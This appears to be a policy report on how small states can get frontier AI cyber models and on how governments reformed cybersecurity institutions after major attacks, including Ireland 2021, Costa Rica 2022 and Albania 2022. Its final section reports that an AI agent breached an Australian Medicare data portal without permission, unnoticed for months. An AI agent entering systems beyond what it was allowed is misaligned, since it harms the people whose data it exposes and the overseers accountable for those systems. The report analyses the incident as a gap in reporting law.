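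Small states have even less to offer than middle powers. They may get more from an ally that has both the model and the people to use it. Australia has access to Mythos and has already checked parts of Palau's network for vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's terms allow it, Australian specialists could run the model on Palau's systems and help fix any flaws they find. Palau would depend on two foreign governments, but it wouldn't have to check hundreds of reports itself.

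Chatham House prefers that countries bargain as a group. It proposes strengthening an existing network on AI risks, whose members include the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan, so that members can share information and support each other's response teams in a crisis. A group would also have some leverage over AI companies, which want customers to trust them and want to avoid systemic disruption.

The EU is the best test so far of whether pressure can win access. Finance ministers, central bankers and 30 members of the European Parliament pressed for it, and from August the Commission could enforce EU rules on the most powerful AI models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September. The Commission hasn't said whether the pressure led to this. Even if it did, a group of Caribbean or Pacific states would have less to bargain with, because it has neither the EU's market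 nor its laws.

Such a group could still negotiate a shared price and training, as California did for its cities. But halving the price of Mythos 5.2 would save the island state only $3,000, so the group should ask for engineers before discounts.

Some governments may do better to build their own capacity before seeking access to frontier AI. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) raises the question of institutional capacity as well as access. Building capacity first makes sense where nobody has time to install the patches a government already has. Staff who know the network are also useful whichever model the government uses, and a foreign government can't withdraw them as it could withdraw access to a model.

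In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Training specialists takes years, so a government that waits to prepare until it has enough of them may still be waiting when attackers get such a model. But it can do the most useful preparation, such as listing its systems, in weeks.

Regional bodies could widen access without requiring every small state to qualify. Suppose twelve states use the same tax software, and a review of it produces 100 reports that take two hours each to check. If each state did its own review, checking would take 2,400 hours in total. A regional team could check the reports once, in 200 hours, and send each member a short list of confirmed flaws with instructions. Each state would still have to install the fixes. Existing regional networks mostly share warnings and training, so somebody would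 also have to pay for the team.

Security companies can play a similar role. In June, OpenAI began letting vetted companies use GPT-5.5, with its trusted-access permissions, in their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic has planned a similar arrangement for Mythos. The supplier goes through the vetting, and the government buys a service that can include people who check the results.

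This is probably the easiest route for a state with four specialists, but the supplier can lose access to the model as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June. The contract should require the supplier to keep monitoring the network without that model, and to hand over every confirmed flaw in a form the government's own staff can use.

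## What do studies show about institutional change after major attacks?

Hiring specialists, pooling security across ministries and letting a small team disconnect servers all require money or political authority. A government may find both only after a major incident, meaning an attack that disrupts public services or exposes state data badly enough that political leaders have to respond. There is little research on what happens after such incidents. The best studies suggest that attacks attract attention quickly, but that improving institutions can take years and depends on more than the attack.

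### Three theories of policy change

Political scientists developed the main theories with other problems in mind, but each can be applied to cyberattacks. Suppose ransomware shuts a country's customs offices for two weeks.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their policy area. They could also lead interest groups to organise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. After the customs attack, for example, importers might demand better security across government, while the software supplier insists that one careless employee was to blame. The theory predicts that a new debate will follow, but not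 necessarily a new law. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that some harmful events never become focusing events, and that policy change also requires people to learn from what happened.

Many cyberattacks don't fit this theory well, because the usual definition of a focusing event also requires the public and policymakers to learn of it at about the same time. People notice when ransomware closes customs, but a government can keep quiet about stolen files. The European Commission confirmed the autumn attack on its systems four weeks after seeing the first signs. We should therefore expect ransomware to produce more political reaction than espionage, even when espionage does more damage.

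John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, explains why attention to a problem often isn't enough to change policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe policymaking in this theory as three separate "streams": problems, proposed policies and politics. A policy window is a brief chance to bring them together. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can open when a problem is newly recognised, the government changes or the national mood shifts. It closes when the crisis passes, a key official leaves or no single solution emerges.

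*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2013) stresses that attention can shift dramatically while policy stays the same, because policymakers also need the willingness and ability to act. In the customs example, a country that already has a draft law and a costed plan could adopt both within months, while one that starts drafting after the attack may finish after ministers have moved on. If Kingdon is right, a CERT with no hope of more money this year should still write down how it would spend an increase.

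Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events, a definition Birkland (2018) considers too broad. If anything that catches a minister's attention counts, the theory is hard to test, because a researcher can find a focusing event before almost any reform.

Punctuated equilibrium theory describes change as long periods of stability with occasional large jumps. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain that political leaders can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to communities of specialists, who make small adjustments. Occasionally the specialists lose control of an issue, and newcomers rewrite the rules and set up institutions that last after public interest fades. One huge event can cause this, but so can an accumulation of small ones.

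Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers can't say which of the three was the main cause.

Under this theory, most attacks on a customs office would lead to a few repairs, and a rare one would lead to a new national agency that outlasts the crisis. Both outcomes fit the theory, so no single country can confirm or refute it. Testing it would require measuring how much changed after each of many attacks.

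### Changes on paper and in practice

Any such measure has to separate what a government announces from what it does.

| Kind of change | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|
| Law, strategy or new body | The published text |
| Money | Spending in the final accounts, not the promised budget |
| Staff | Posts still filled a year later |
| Authority | A case where the new body made a ministry disconnect a server |
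| Performance | Faster patching, or fewer hours of lost services |

New bodies and strategies are the easiest kind of change to make and to count. *Developing Digital Capacity* (Oppenheimer, 2021) reports that a national cyber task force in Senegal met only twice in the year after the government created it. Botswana's 2019 strategy made an unusually specific proposal to spend 0.3% of the annual government budget on its recommendations, but only the accounts could show whether the government provided the money.

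Binding laws can also be hard to implement. *Addressing the Cybersecurity Skills Shortage in Lithuania* (2026) warns that a lack of specialists threatens the implementation of NIS2, the EU's directive on network security.

### Lithuania's decade

The most useful single-country study is about Lithuania, which has fewer than three million people. In *Gradually and then suddenly* (2024), Ramūnas Vilpišauskas, a political scientist at Vilnius University, uses punctuated equilibrium theory to trace how the country's cybersecurity policy changed in response to attacks attributed to Russia. He draws on laws, audits, news reports and five interviews with current and former officials.

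In June 2008, attackers hit more than 300 Lithuanian websites, and within days people were calling on the government to respond faster. Lithuania had its first national cybersecurity programme in 2011, but a January 2012 news headline called the funding "non-existent". A cybersecurity law followed in 2014 and a national centre in 2015, according to Bankauskaitė's *Cyber warfare kindles a wave of Lithuanian deep tech*. Even then, state auditors called the public sector's cybersecurity mediocre. In June 2016, the chair of parliament's national security committee reported that the country had no coordinated cyber defence.

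Vilpišauskas concludes that Lithuania took a decade to build an adequate legal and institutional framework. He names several obstacles:

- Policymakers didn't understand cybersecurity well.
- They gave it little attention and few other resources.
- Responsibility was split between institutions that coordinated badly.

An attack can temporarily correct a government's lack of attention to cyber defence. But it doesn't give ministers an understanding of how networks work, and it may intensify disputes between rival agencies over who is in charge.

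Two political events helped more. After Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014, Lithuanian politicians began to treat cybersecurity as part of national security. Parliamentary elections then opened a window for reform, and the major changes came in 2017 and 2018. This fits Kingdon's theory well, because the problem had been on the agenda for years before the politics changed. The pattern of slow change followed by sudden change also fits punctuated equilibrium theory.

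Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger shock, but Vilpišauskas finds that it led only to operational changes. The 2018 framework may have been good enough to keep, or it may have become hard to change. However, Malužinas writes in *Lithuanian Cybersecurity Strategy Development Model for 2022-2024* that the events of 2014 and 2022 required numerous legal and organisational changes as well as operational ones.

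Lithuania's Cyber Defence Command began work on 1 January 2025, according to the Ministry of National Defence's *Overview of the Cybersecurity Status in Lithuania*. Its creation makes the period after 2022 look less stable. If the command was a response to the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it took almost three years, and an article published in 2024 came too early to assess it.

The interviews have limits too. Three of the five were with current or former defence ministry officials, including a former minister. These officials may have been inclined to see the reform as a success because it gave the ministry the leading role. Only one interview took place after the 2022 invasion.

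EU law could also explain the timing. It required every member state to adopt network security rules by May 2018, so Lithuania would have had to pass some legislation around then even without a Russian threat. The study is stronger evidence that attacks alone were not enough to produce adequate institutions, because Lithuania was attacked for years before it had them.

### Do outside experts make a difference?

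Oppenheimer studied a much larger group, collecting 185 national cybersecurity documents from 109 countries and territories. He tested what made a government more likely to publish its first one. He was mainly interested in cyber reviews, in which invited foreign specialists meet officials from across the government and write recommendations. Many of these reviews follow a method from the University of Oxford that the World Bank and others also use.

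He used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here the event is publishing a first strategy, and the model gives a hazard ratio for each factor:

**rate with a review = rate without a review × hazard ratio**

The ratio for reviews was 3.24. If a government without a review had a 1% chance of publishing a strategy each month, a number invented for illustration, its chance over two years would be about 21%. With a review, it would be about 54%.

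Oppenheimer also ran the model separately for strategies from technical bodies, such as communications ministries, and from other bodies, mostly defence, police and justice.

| Factor | All strategies | Technical bodies | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 3.24 | 2.88 | 1.67 (unclear) |
| Each additional severe rival | 1.35 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Each ally with a strategy | 1.01 | 1.00 (unclear) | 1.02 |
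| Each economic partner with a strategy | 1.04 | 0.99 (unclear) | 1.02 (unclear) |

A ratio above 1 means faster publication. "Unclear" means that the model found no statistically significant straight-line effect.

The evidence that reviews have an effect is better for technical bodies than for other bodies. Oppenheimer goes further and concludes that reviews have no effect outside technical bodies, which is too strong because the figure of 1.67 is based on only 48 published strategies and is compatible with a large effect.

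The result for rivals suggests that a sense of threat leads security ministries to produce strategies sooner. But the model counts hostile relationships, such as the one between India and Pakistan, rather than cyberattacks, so it doesn't test whether being attacked leads to a strategy.

The dataset also can't show whether anyone's networks became safer, and it leaves out action plans, the documents that set out how a government will put its strategy into practice. The number of certified security specialists per person made no clear difference to the publication of a strategy, so a government can apparently produce one without the people to carry it out. The metadata of Senegal's strategy listed an officer of a Commonwealth telecommunications organisation as its drafter.

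Governments that already want a strategy could also be the ones that invite experts, in which case the reviews may not have led to the strategies. Oppenheimer considers this and cites Senegal as evidence against it, because the earlier task force there had achieved little before the review. His other examples are less convincing. The introduction to Mozambique's review includes a request for the visiting team to help develop a strategy, so somebody had already decided to have one. Bermuda published its strategy only five months after its review, so work on it may have started beforehand.

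Still, a review takes a few days of officials' time, and the model controls for differences in wealth, internet use and government effectiveness. For a country with no plan, inviting a review seems a reasonable way to have a draft ready before a policy window opens.

### Copying other governments

A government may also adopt a policy because its neighbours and allies have. In Oppenheimer's model, the effect of each economic partner is small, but the effects compound. If each partner with a strategy raised the rate of publication by 3.6% (the unrounded figure for the ratio of 1.04), twenty such partners would roughly double it.

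Three NATO members had cyber security strategies in 2008, and all 29 had them in 2018. Earlier research had not tied this spread to which states had suffered attacks. Kuus (2024), in *The Emergence of Cyber Security as a National Security Policy Concern*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, looked for its causes in Canada, Croatia and Lithuania by reading their strategies and interviewing 14 experts and policymakers. She found that the main drivers were new technology and states copying one another.

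This seems to conflict with Vilpišauskas, who gives much more weight to the Russian threat in Lithuania. But Kuus asks why cybersecurity became a policy concern, while Vilpišauskas asks why institutions changed so late. Both could be right, since a government could copy its allies' strategy and wait for a frightening event before paying for it. Interviews are an imperfect way to separate these causes, because officials who wrote a strategy may prefer to remember learning from allies rather than reacting to a crisis.

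After an attack on one country, its allies might copy the changes it makes to its laws. *Punctuated Diffusion*, a conference abstract by Isti Marta Sukma, proposes to test this in the US, Japan, India and Australia by following four to six Chinese cyber campaigns between 2015 and 2025. The abstract reports no results, but Sukma expects the US or Australia to act first, then Japan, then India, with similar wording in policies adopted within 24 months of an attack.

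Similar wording would be good evidence of copying, but the timing alone would not show that the attack caused the law. If a country passes relevant laws at random times, averaging one every 18 months, there is a 74% chance that it will pass at least one in the 24 months after any given date. The study would need to show that laws are more common after attacks than at other times.

### What attacks do to public opinion

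Attacks could also lead to reform by changing what voters want. In *The Microfoundations of State Cybersecurity*, Kostyuk and Wayne (2021) used a survey experiment to test how people respond to different kinds of data breach. A personally relevant breach made people see more risk and become more willing to take precautions, but it changed their actual online behaviour less. Voters might similarly want safer public services but object to the spending required.

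Emotions also seem to matter. Other experiments link anger after an attack to support for strict cybersecurity policies. After ransomware disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020, researchers surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state, soon after news coverage peaked. Exposure to the attack lowered their confidence in the government's ability to prevent future ones. Dread lowered confidence more than anger raised it.

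The Düsseldorf survey has the advantage of studying a real attack, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign exposure to it. They instead compared people who were otherwise similar, and may have missed some differences. A fall in confidence also may not lead to a larger budget. A minister might respond by paying for better defences, or by trying harder to keep the next attack quiet.

### Why cause is hard to show

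Reforms that follow an attack often have earlier origins, such as the EU deadline in Lithuania's case. A minister has an incentive to present a law already in preparation as a response to the crisis. Researchers can check whether a reform was already planned by looking for drafts and budget requests from before the attack, though governments don't always publish them.

Hidden incidents cause a different error. If a government hides a serious breach and then doubles its security budget, researchers will record a reform without an attack. If it hides the breach and changes nothing, they will miss the case. The known cases are therefore mostly those that a government couldn't hide or chose to reveal.

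Researchers also tend to study famous attacks. *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia* (Carmichael, 2025), for example, examines decisions after cybersecurity crises in a country well known for its response to them. Such studies can explain how a reform happened, but not how often attacks lead to one. Suppose 50 governments suffer major attacks, ten carry out large reforms, and researchers write about eight of those ten. Someone who read only those eight studies would think that reform always follows a major attack, although only 20% of the attacked governments reformed.

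Even if every case were public, there would be few to compare. The countries also differ in wealth, alliances, enemies and when they were attacked. With a dozen countries and as many plausible causes, several explanations will fit the evidence equally well.

Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, because a successful reform can increase the number of recorded incidents. For example, if true incidents fall from 10,000 to 8,000 but staff detect and record 50% of them instead of 20%, recorded incidents double from 2,000 to 4,000. Lithuania recorded 3,874 cyber incidents in 2024, 63% more than the year before. LRT's *Cybersecurity report records more attacks against Lithuania* (2025) quotes an official report that attributes the rise to better awareness and reporting rather than a greater threat.

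Studies can also overestimate the effect of reforms, because governments usually reform after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better even if they did nothing.

### A study that would do better

A better study would choose attacks by a fixed rule, such as including every attack that kept an essential public service offline for more than 24 hours. Such outages are hard to hide, and the rule would include attacks that led to no reform, though it would still miss espionage.

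The researchers would then match each attacked government with similar ones that had no such attack, ideally with the same donors and the same obligations under regional law. For every government, they would record all five kinds of change in the earlier table, from three years before the attack to ten years after it. A two-year study of Lithuania starting in 2008 would have missed its main reform.

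The effect of the attack is the difference between the two groups' changes:

**effect = change in attacked governments − change in similar governments**

Suppose attacked governments go from ten filled security posts to 25 on average, while the others go from ten to 18. The attack would then account for seven of the 15 new posts, assuming that both groups would otherwise have added the same number. Comparing the groups over the three earlier years helps to check that assumption.

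Researchers could study institutional change on a smaller scale using the theft of 82 Flemish municipalities' data from their shared supplier. Whether a municipality was hit depended largely on which supplier it used, so researchers could compare the 82 with similar Flemish municipalities that used other suppliers. Each year, they could ask both groups how many security staff they employ, how fast they patch and whether they check their suppliers.

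The municipalities share a language, a regional government and most of their laws, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between countries. But officials in the municipalities that escaped will also hear about the attack, and some will tighten their own security in response. The comparison would then understate the attack's effect.

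## What did particular countries change after a major attack?

Estonia, Ireland, Costa Rica, Albania and Vanuatu each suffered a major incident between 2007 and 2022, and each has had at least four years to respond. Their experiences show how long reforms took, who paid for them and what happened when attackers came back. Because these cases are famous, they can't show how often attacks lead to reform. Estonia and Ireland are much richer than the other three, which helps to distinguish problems caused by a lack of money from other problems.

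### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks, DDoS attacks flooded the websites of ministries, parliament, newspapers and the largest banks. People had trouble reading the news and using online banking, but the attackers didn't destroy any important systems.

When Estonia was attacked in 2007, it already had a CERT, founded the year before. It had also proposed a NATO cyber defence centre in 2004, so the attacks can't have been the original reason for the centre, though they probably sped up its creation. In May 2008, seven NATO members agreed to set up the centre, known as CCDCOE, in Tallinn, and Estonia adopted its first national cybersecurity strategy.

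Other changes took longer. In 2011, Estonia turned its state IT centre into the Information System Authority, which leads the protection of public networks. It passed a general cybersecurity law only in 2018, when EU rules required one. Estonia paid for its own agencies, while the NATO centre's costs are shared by the countries that sponsor it.

In August 2022, Estonia removed more Soviet monuments and faced its heaviest DDoS attacks since 2007. Most websites stayed online, which is good evidence that Estonia had learned to handle them. It had been less successful at protecting data. In 2021, a hacker downloaded about 286,000 identity photos from a database run by the Information System Authority, the agency responsible for the country's cybersecurity.

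### Ireland's health service, 2021

On 14 May 2021, the criminal group Conti encrypted computers across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public hospitals. The HSE switched off its whole network to stop the ransomware from spreading. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments.

Conti demanded about $20 million. The government refused to pay, and six days after the attack the group handed over the decryption key for free. Even with the key, the HSE needed about four months to restore nearly all its software.

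The HSE commissioned a review from the consultancy PwC and published it in December 2021. PwC found that the attackers had got in eight weeks before they encrypted the HSE's systems, when an employee opened a malicious attachment. The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff for more than 70,000 devices, and no senior official whose main job was security. Its antivirus software had raised alerts, but nobody had investigated them properly.

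Conti also got into Ireland's Department of Health, where defenders spotted the intrusion and stopped most of the damage. The department is far smaller than the HSE, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that the HSE could have prevented much of the damage to its own systems by following up alerts.

In July 2021, Irish ministers agreed to increase the staff of the National Cyber Security Centre from 25 to 45 within 18 months and to at least 70 within five years. They could decide this quickly because a review of the centre's staffing was already under way when the Conti ransomware attack happened. The government did not publish the outline of a bill to give the centre legal powers until August 2024, more than three years after the attack.

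Ireland paid for all this itself. The HSE had spent about €80 million responding to the attack by late 2022. The state auditor reported that the HSE wanted another €657 million over seven years to improve its systems, a sum that few governments with limited budgets could consider.

### Costa Rica, 2022: two attacks in six weeks

Conti attacked Costa Rica eleven months after it attacked Ireland. A second group, Hive, then attacked Costa Rica's health service. The two attacks on Costa Rica hit different systems and had different effects, though many accounts merge them.

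Costa Rica had created a national response team, CSIRT-CR, by decree in 2012. But Pacheco (2026) reports in *Micitt* that state cybersecurity depended on three people who worked from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., Monday to Friday. Mario Robles, whose security company White Jaguars helped with the response, says in The World's *Son of Conti* that fewer than five people handled security controls for more than 300 institutions.

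Jorge Mora, who helped lead the response at the science and technology ministry (MICITT), says officials had warned the government that such an attack was likely, but "they didn't listen". PwC's review of Conti's attack on Ireland had also been public for four months by then. Robles recalls that people in Costa Rica felt such an attack couldn't happen there.

Conti probed the finance ministry for about a week. By the early hours of Monday 18 April, just after the Easter weekend, it had encrypted files and disabled the online tax service and the customs system. Robles estimates that the attack affected more than 800 of the ministry's servers, according to Q Costa Rica's *Conti’s Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era*. Importers had no working alternative for ten days, until the government introduced a paper form that took days to process.

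Conti tried to break into other public bodies almost every day until 2 May. It defaced MICITT's website and stole emails from the weather service. The official count was 27 institutions targeted, including some where the attack failed, although reports often say that Conti hit about 30. President Rodrigo Chaves said nine of the 27 were "very affected".

Conti, the criminal group that attacked Costa Rica, first demanded $10 million and later $20 million. The government refused to pay, and Conti published 672 GB of stolen files. Conti also urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government, which is unusual for a criminal group. The security company AdvIntel thought Conti was already winding down its brand and wanted publicity to cover its members' move to other groups.

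Hive struck the Costa Rican Social Security Fund (CCSS), which runs the public health service, on 31 May. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* reports that the CCSS had to shut down all its critical systems, including its digital health records and its system for collecting social security contributions. Hive reportedly asked for $5 million in bitcoin. Costa Rica didn't pay this ransom either.

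The attack affected 759 of the health service's 1,500 servers and, according to local reports, 10,400 computers. By 6 June, the service had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, about 7% of the total, while 484,215 had gone ahead. These figures cover only the first week and don't include harm to patients whose appointments went ahead but whose doctors couldn't open their records.

Researchers disagree about whether Conti was involved in the second attack. Hive had some links to Conti, but nobody has shown publicly that the same people carried out both attacks.

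### How a two-day estimate became the total loss

The most common figure for Costa Rica's losses is $125 million. CCDCOE gives this as the loss in the first 48 hours and traces it to a Facebook post by the country's Chamber of Foreign Trade on 19 April 2022. *Ransomware en Costa Rica* (Carrillo-Espinoza, 2026) instead puts direct losses from the whole Conti campaign at more than $125 million. It thus treats an early estimate for two days as the total for a disruption that lasted until late June.

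Another estimate from the time put importers' and exporters' losses at $38 million a day. That would be $76 million over two days, about 40% less than the chamber's figure.

Multiplying either estimate by the length of the disruption wouldn't give a reliable total. Holding a container in port for a week has real costs, although most of its contents can still be sold later. But neither estimate includes the cost of rebuilding the government's systems or any costs from the Hive attack six weeks later. Carrillo-Espinoza acknowledges that the economic figures come from third parties because some institutions haven't disclosed their recovery costs. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total.

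The technical causes are clearer. Carrillo-Espinoza used public sources to reconstruct attacks on the CCSS, the transport ministry and the state oil company, RECOPE. None of them had separated its networks or kept backups that attackers couldn't reach. In the two cases where the entry point is known, the attackers used phishing or a remote-access service exposed to the internet rather than zero-days. The cheap controls described earlier are meant to fix these weaknesses. However, the three cases were chosen partly because information about them was available, so they may not be typical.

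### Emergency powers and foreign money

The Conti attack on Costa Rica began three weeks before a change of government. The outgoing administration ordered ministries to install updates, change passwords, switch off unneeded services and report incidents to CSIRT-CR. *Estado de la ciberseguridad en Costa Rica 2025* (Vega Briceño, Lemaitre Picado and colleagues, 2026) explains that the directive was binding on central government but only urged decentralised bodies to comply. It therefore did not bind the CCSS, the decentralised body where the Hive attack caused the most visible harm to the public, though a binding order might not have stopped that attack.

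Chaves took office on 8 May and immediately declared a national emergency, the first by any country over a cyberattack. Mora, who had left the day before, considered this unnecessary, and the previous government had worried about the signal it would send abroad. But the declaration allowed donations and transfers to the National Emergency Fund to pay for the response, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rican Emergencies Commission with Green Light to Develop a Cybersecurity Crisis*.

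The US, Spain, Israel and Microsoft quickly gave technical assistance. Mora says the US, Spain and private companies provided software and details of Conti's methods that "blocked Conti a lot". The US also offered $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. In January 2023, European and US authorities shut down Hive's infrastructure.

Funding took much longer. Chaves asked the US for it directly, according to Defense One's *State Department To Give Costa Rica $25M For Cybersecurity* (2023). The US announced $25 million at the end of March 2023, almost a year after the first attack. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) describes a national SOC and protections for government systems. The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense* reports that most of the money was for the SOC.

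Costa Rica then needed rules for receiving and distributing the donation. It issued them by decree in June 2024, 26 months after Conti's attack. A US foundation managed the spending, which covered equipment, temporary SOC services and outside companies to detect and respond to attacks. The 18 ministries came first, followed by bodies that run essential services. Each recipient had to name a technical contact and keep an inventory of what it received.

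The donation was larger than MICITT's entire budget for 2025, which also covers science, telecommunications and digital government, so MICITT could hardly have paid for the project from its own funds. Its budget was ₡10,213 million at the start of the year and ₡9,727 million at the end, or about $21 million at the March 2026 exchange rate, according to the finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026).

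The decree also tried to keep defences running after donor money ended. From 2025, institutions had to plan how they would pay for licences, updates and monitoring themselves from 2026. Vega Briceño and colleagues warn that this depends on whether each institution has the money and treats security as a priority. A government could meet the planning requirement and still cut the budget a year later.

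The project nearly ended sooner, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver that kept Costa Rica's cyber programme going, according to The Cipher Brief (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *U.S. Cybersecurity Funding to Latin America* links the waiver to Rubio's visit to the country. Rubio also promised support for Costa Rica's 5G networks. The Costa Rican government had tried to exclude high-risk suppliers from those networks, so the US had its own reasons to continue.

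### What Costa Rica had by late 2026

Costa Rica's cybersecurity strategy for 2023–2027 called for dedicated security staff in every ministry, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law. In June 2025, a decree created a Cybersecurity Directorate within the science and technology ministry (MICITT), with two departments: the national incident response team (CSIRT-CR) and a national security operations centre. The decree replaced one from 2012, so the country did not end up with old and new response teams doing the same work.

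The decree requires central government bodies to report incidents within 24 hours and take part in regular security assessments. It also lets the directorate ask for access to their systems during an emergency. Like the 2022 directive, it has less power over the rest of the state.

The directorate now has 21 specialists and operates around the clock. Its head, Gezer Molina, says incidents always happen at night, at weekends and on public holidays. By the earlier calculation, 21 people could keep three seats filled day and night, with about four people left for other work. That is a large improvement on three people working office hours, but the team is still small for a whole country.

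MICITT's *Memoria 2025 2026* credits the directorate with helping to end the national emergency, because the country no longer needed extraordinary powers to respond to attacks. The ministry also reports that foreign donors helped set up a forensic laboratory for its own staff, the judicial police and the intelligence service. But it still had vacancies for specialists and little money for new projects. MICITT's *Informe de Evaluación Anual 2025* records 27 new posts from May 2025 for the whole ministry, not only the directorate.

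Early evidence after the attacks was discouraging. Ransomware encrypted 12 servers at the transport ministry in January 2023. That May, a draft of the national audit office's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (Contraloría General de la República, 2023) reported an "absence of cybersecurity risk management" at the health ministry. The ministry is separate from the CCSS, which Hive had attacked a year earlier, but it should have been one of the first places to improve.

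More recent results are mixed. MICITT handled 35 incidents in public institutions between January and late November 2026, compared with 15 in all of 2025. Better monitoring and reporting may explain some of the increase. Molina says none of the successful attacks in 2026 paralysed an institution. This is probably the best sign of progress, although Molina is the official responsible for preventing such attacks.

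MICITT also counted more than 75,000 attempted attacks on the institutions it monitors. Comparing the 35 incidents with that total wouldn't give a meaningful success rate, because some of them happened at institutions it doesn't monitor. The ministry has not confirmed any AI-assisted attacks in the country. The closest case was at a municipality, where investigators found signs of an automated process exploiting the same vulnerability in many government systems.

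Municipalities remain the largest gap. The national SOC monitors "very few" of the 84, and Molina says some have no IT staff. MICITT has given many municipalities security tools, but if one isn't connected to the SOC, the directorate can usually investigate only after an attack.

Legislation has stalled too. In August 2022, Hernandez Rojas (2022) and other members of parliament proposed a cybersecurity law, *Ley de Ciberseguridad de Costa Rica*. Two years later, members were still collecting comments on it, including those in *Consulta Proyecto Expediente N.º 23292* (Rodríguez Calvo and Rodríguez Espinoza, 2024). In November 2026, Molina called the missing law a "debt" and said MICITT was about to present a bill.

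The delay matters because the directorate exists by decree, so a future president could abolish it or change its role without a vote in parliament. It survived the change of government when Chaves's term ended in May 2026, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it will last.

Costa Rica's reforms have also helped its neighbours. Molina says warnings from Costa Rica have helped teams in other countries, including the Dominican Republic, block attacks minutes before they arrived.

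### Albania and Vanuatu, 2022

Albania closed most of its service counters on 1 May 2022 and moved about 95% of public services to a website, e-Albania. On 15 July, attackers linked to the Iranian state encrypted and wiped government systems. Officials took the site offline, and citizens who needed a certificate or permit no longer had a counter to go to instead.

The attackers had been inside for about 14 months, according to an FBI and CISA advisory published that September. They got in through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, which Microsoft had patched in 2019. Albania had passed a cybersecurity law and set up a national authority in 2017, but the patch still had not been installed when the attackers got in, two years after its release.

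Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran on 7 September. Within days, another attack disrupted the police system that records border crossings. US investigators, a US Cyber Command team and Microsoft helped with the response. Prosecutors sought house arrest for five government IT officials, whom they accused of neglecting security. That might make other officials more careful, but it could discourage specialists from taking such jobs or reporting their mistakes.

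Albania passed a new cybersecurity law in March 2024 that strengthened the national authority. The attack wasn't the only reason for the law, which also brought Albania closer to the EU rules it must adopt to join. The same Iranian group has since claimed attacks on Albania's parliament, its statistics office and the city of Tirana. These attacks don't prove that the reforms failed, since a determined state can move on to new targets.

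In Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, an attack in early November 2022 took down government email, websites and shared systems. Staff switched to private email accounts and pen and paper. About a month later, officials had restored around 70% of the network with help from Australian specialists.

Vanuatu had done much of what international guides recommend. It had a CERT from 2018, a cybersecurity strategy running to 2030 and a cybercrime law from 2021. But the government had put many services on one network, and the CERT was too small to restore them alone. Palau's hospital recovered much faster with similar Australian help, though it had far fewer systems to restore.

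The attack on Vanuatu came within days of a new government taking office. In December 2022, Prime Minister Ishmael Kalsakau signed a security agreement with Australia that covered cybersecurity, policing and defence. Opponents objected to it mainly because of Vanuatu's policy of non-alignment. Parliament had not ratified it by the time Kalsakau lost office in September 2023, and the next government wanted to revisit it. Disputes about other issues can therefore delay useful cyber assistance. No public audit seems to show how much Vanuatu's defences have improved since the attack.

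### A review body that didn't last

After Russian intelligence used SolarWinds software to enter US government networks, President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a permanent Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021. Officials and private experts were to investigate major incidents, much as accident investigators study plane crashes, and publish what they learned.

The board completed three reviews. The last and most influential, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers read US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. Microsoft accepted the findings and promised to put security ahead of new features.

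The board had weaknesses from the start. It couldn't force companies to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the results. It also never reviewed the SolarWinds attack that had led to its creation.

In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. It could do so immediately because the board was based on a presidential order, not a law. Costa Rica's directorate has a similar legal weakness, but its permanent staff and the systems it runs make it harder to abolish quickly.

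A small state could get some of the same benefit without a standing board by asking a foreign CERT or an outside company to write a public report after each major incident. PwC's review of the HSE attack, for example, remains useful to other governments whatever happens to Ireland's institutions.

### Early responses to the 2026 attacks

So far, the governments that suffered AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 have mostly taken emergency measures, such as switching systems off. The Dutch agencies asked organisations to keep their logs for longer, which would help future investigations, but the request doesn't include funding for storage or for people to read the logs.

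In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, Information Age reported that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI.

The three-month silence points to a gap in incident reporting laws, which usually put the duty to report on the breached organisation, even though it may not know about the breach. A new rule could also require AI companies to notify a government when their agents enter its systems without permission. Enforcing this against a foreign company would be difficult for a state much smaller than Australia.

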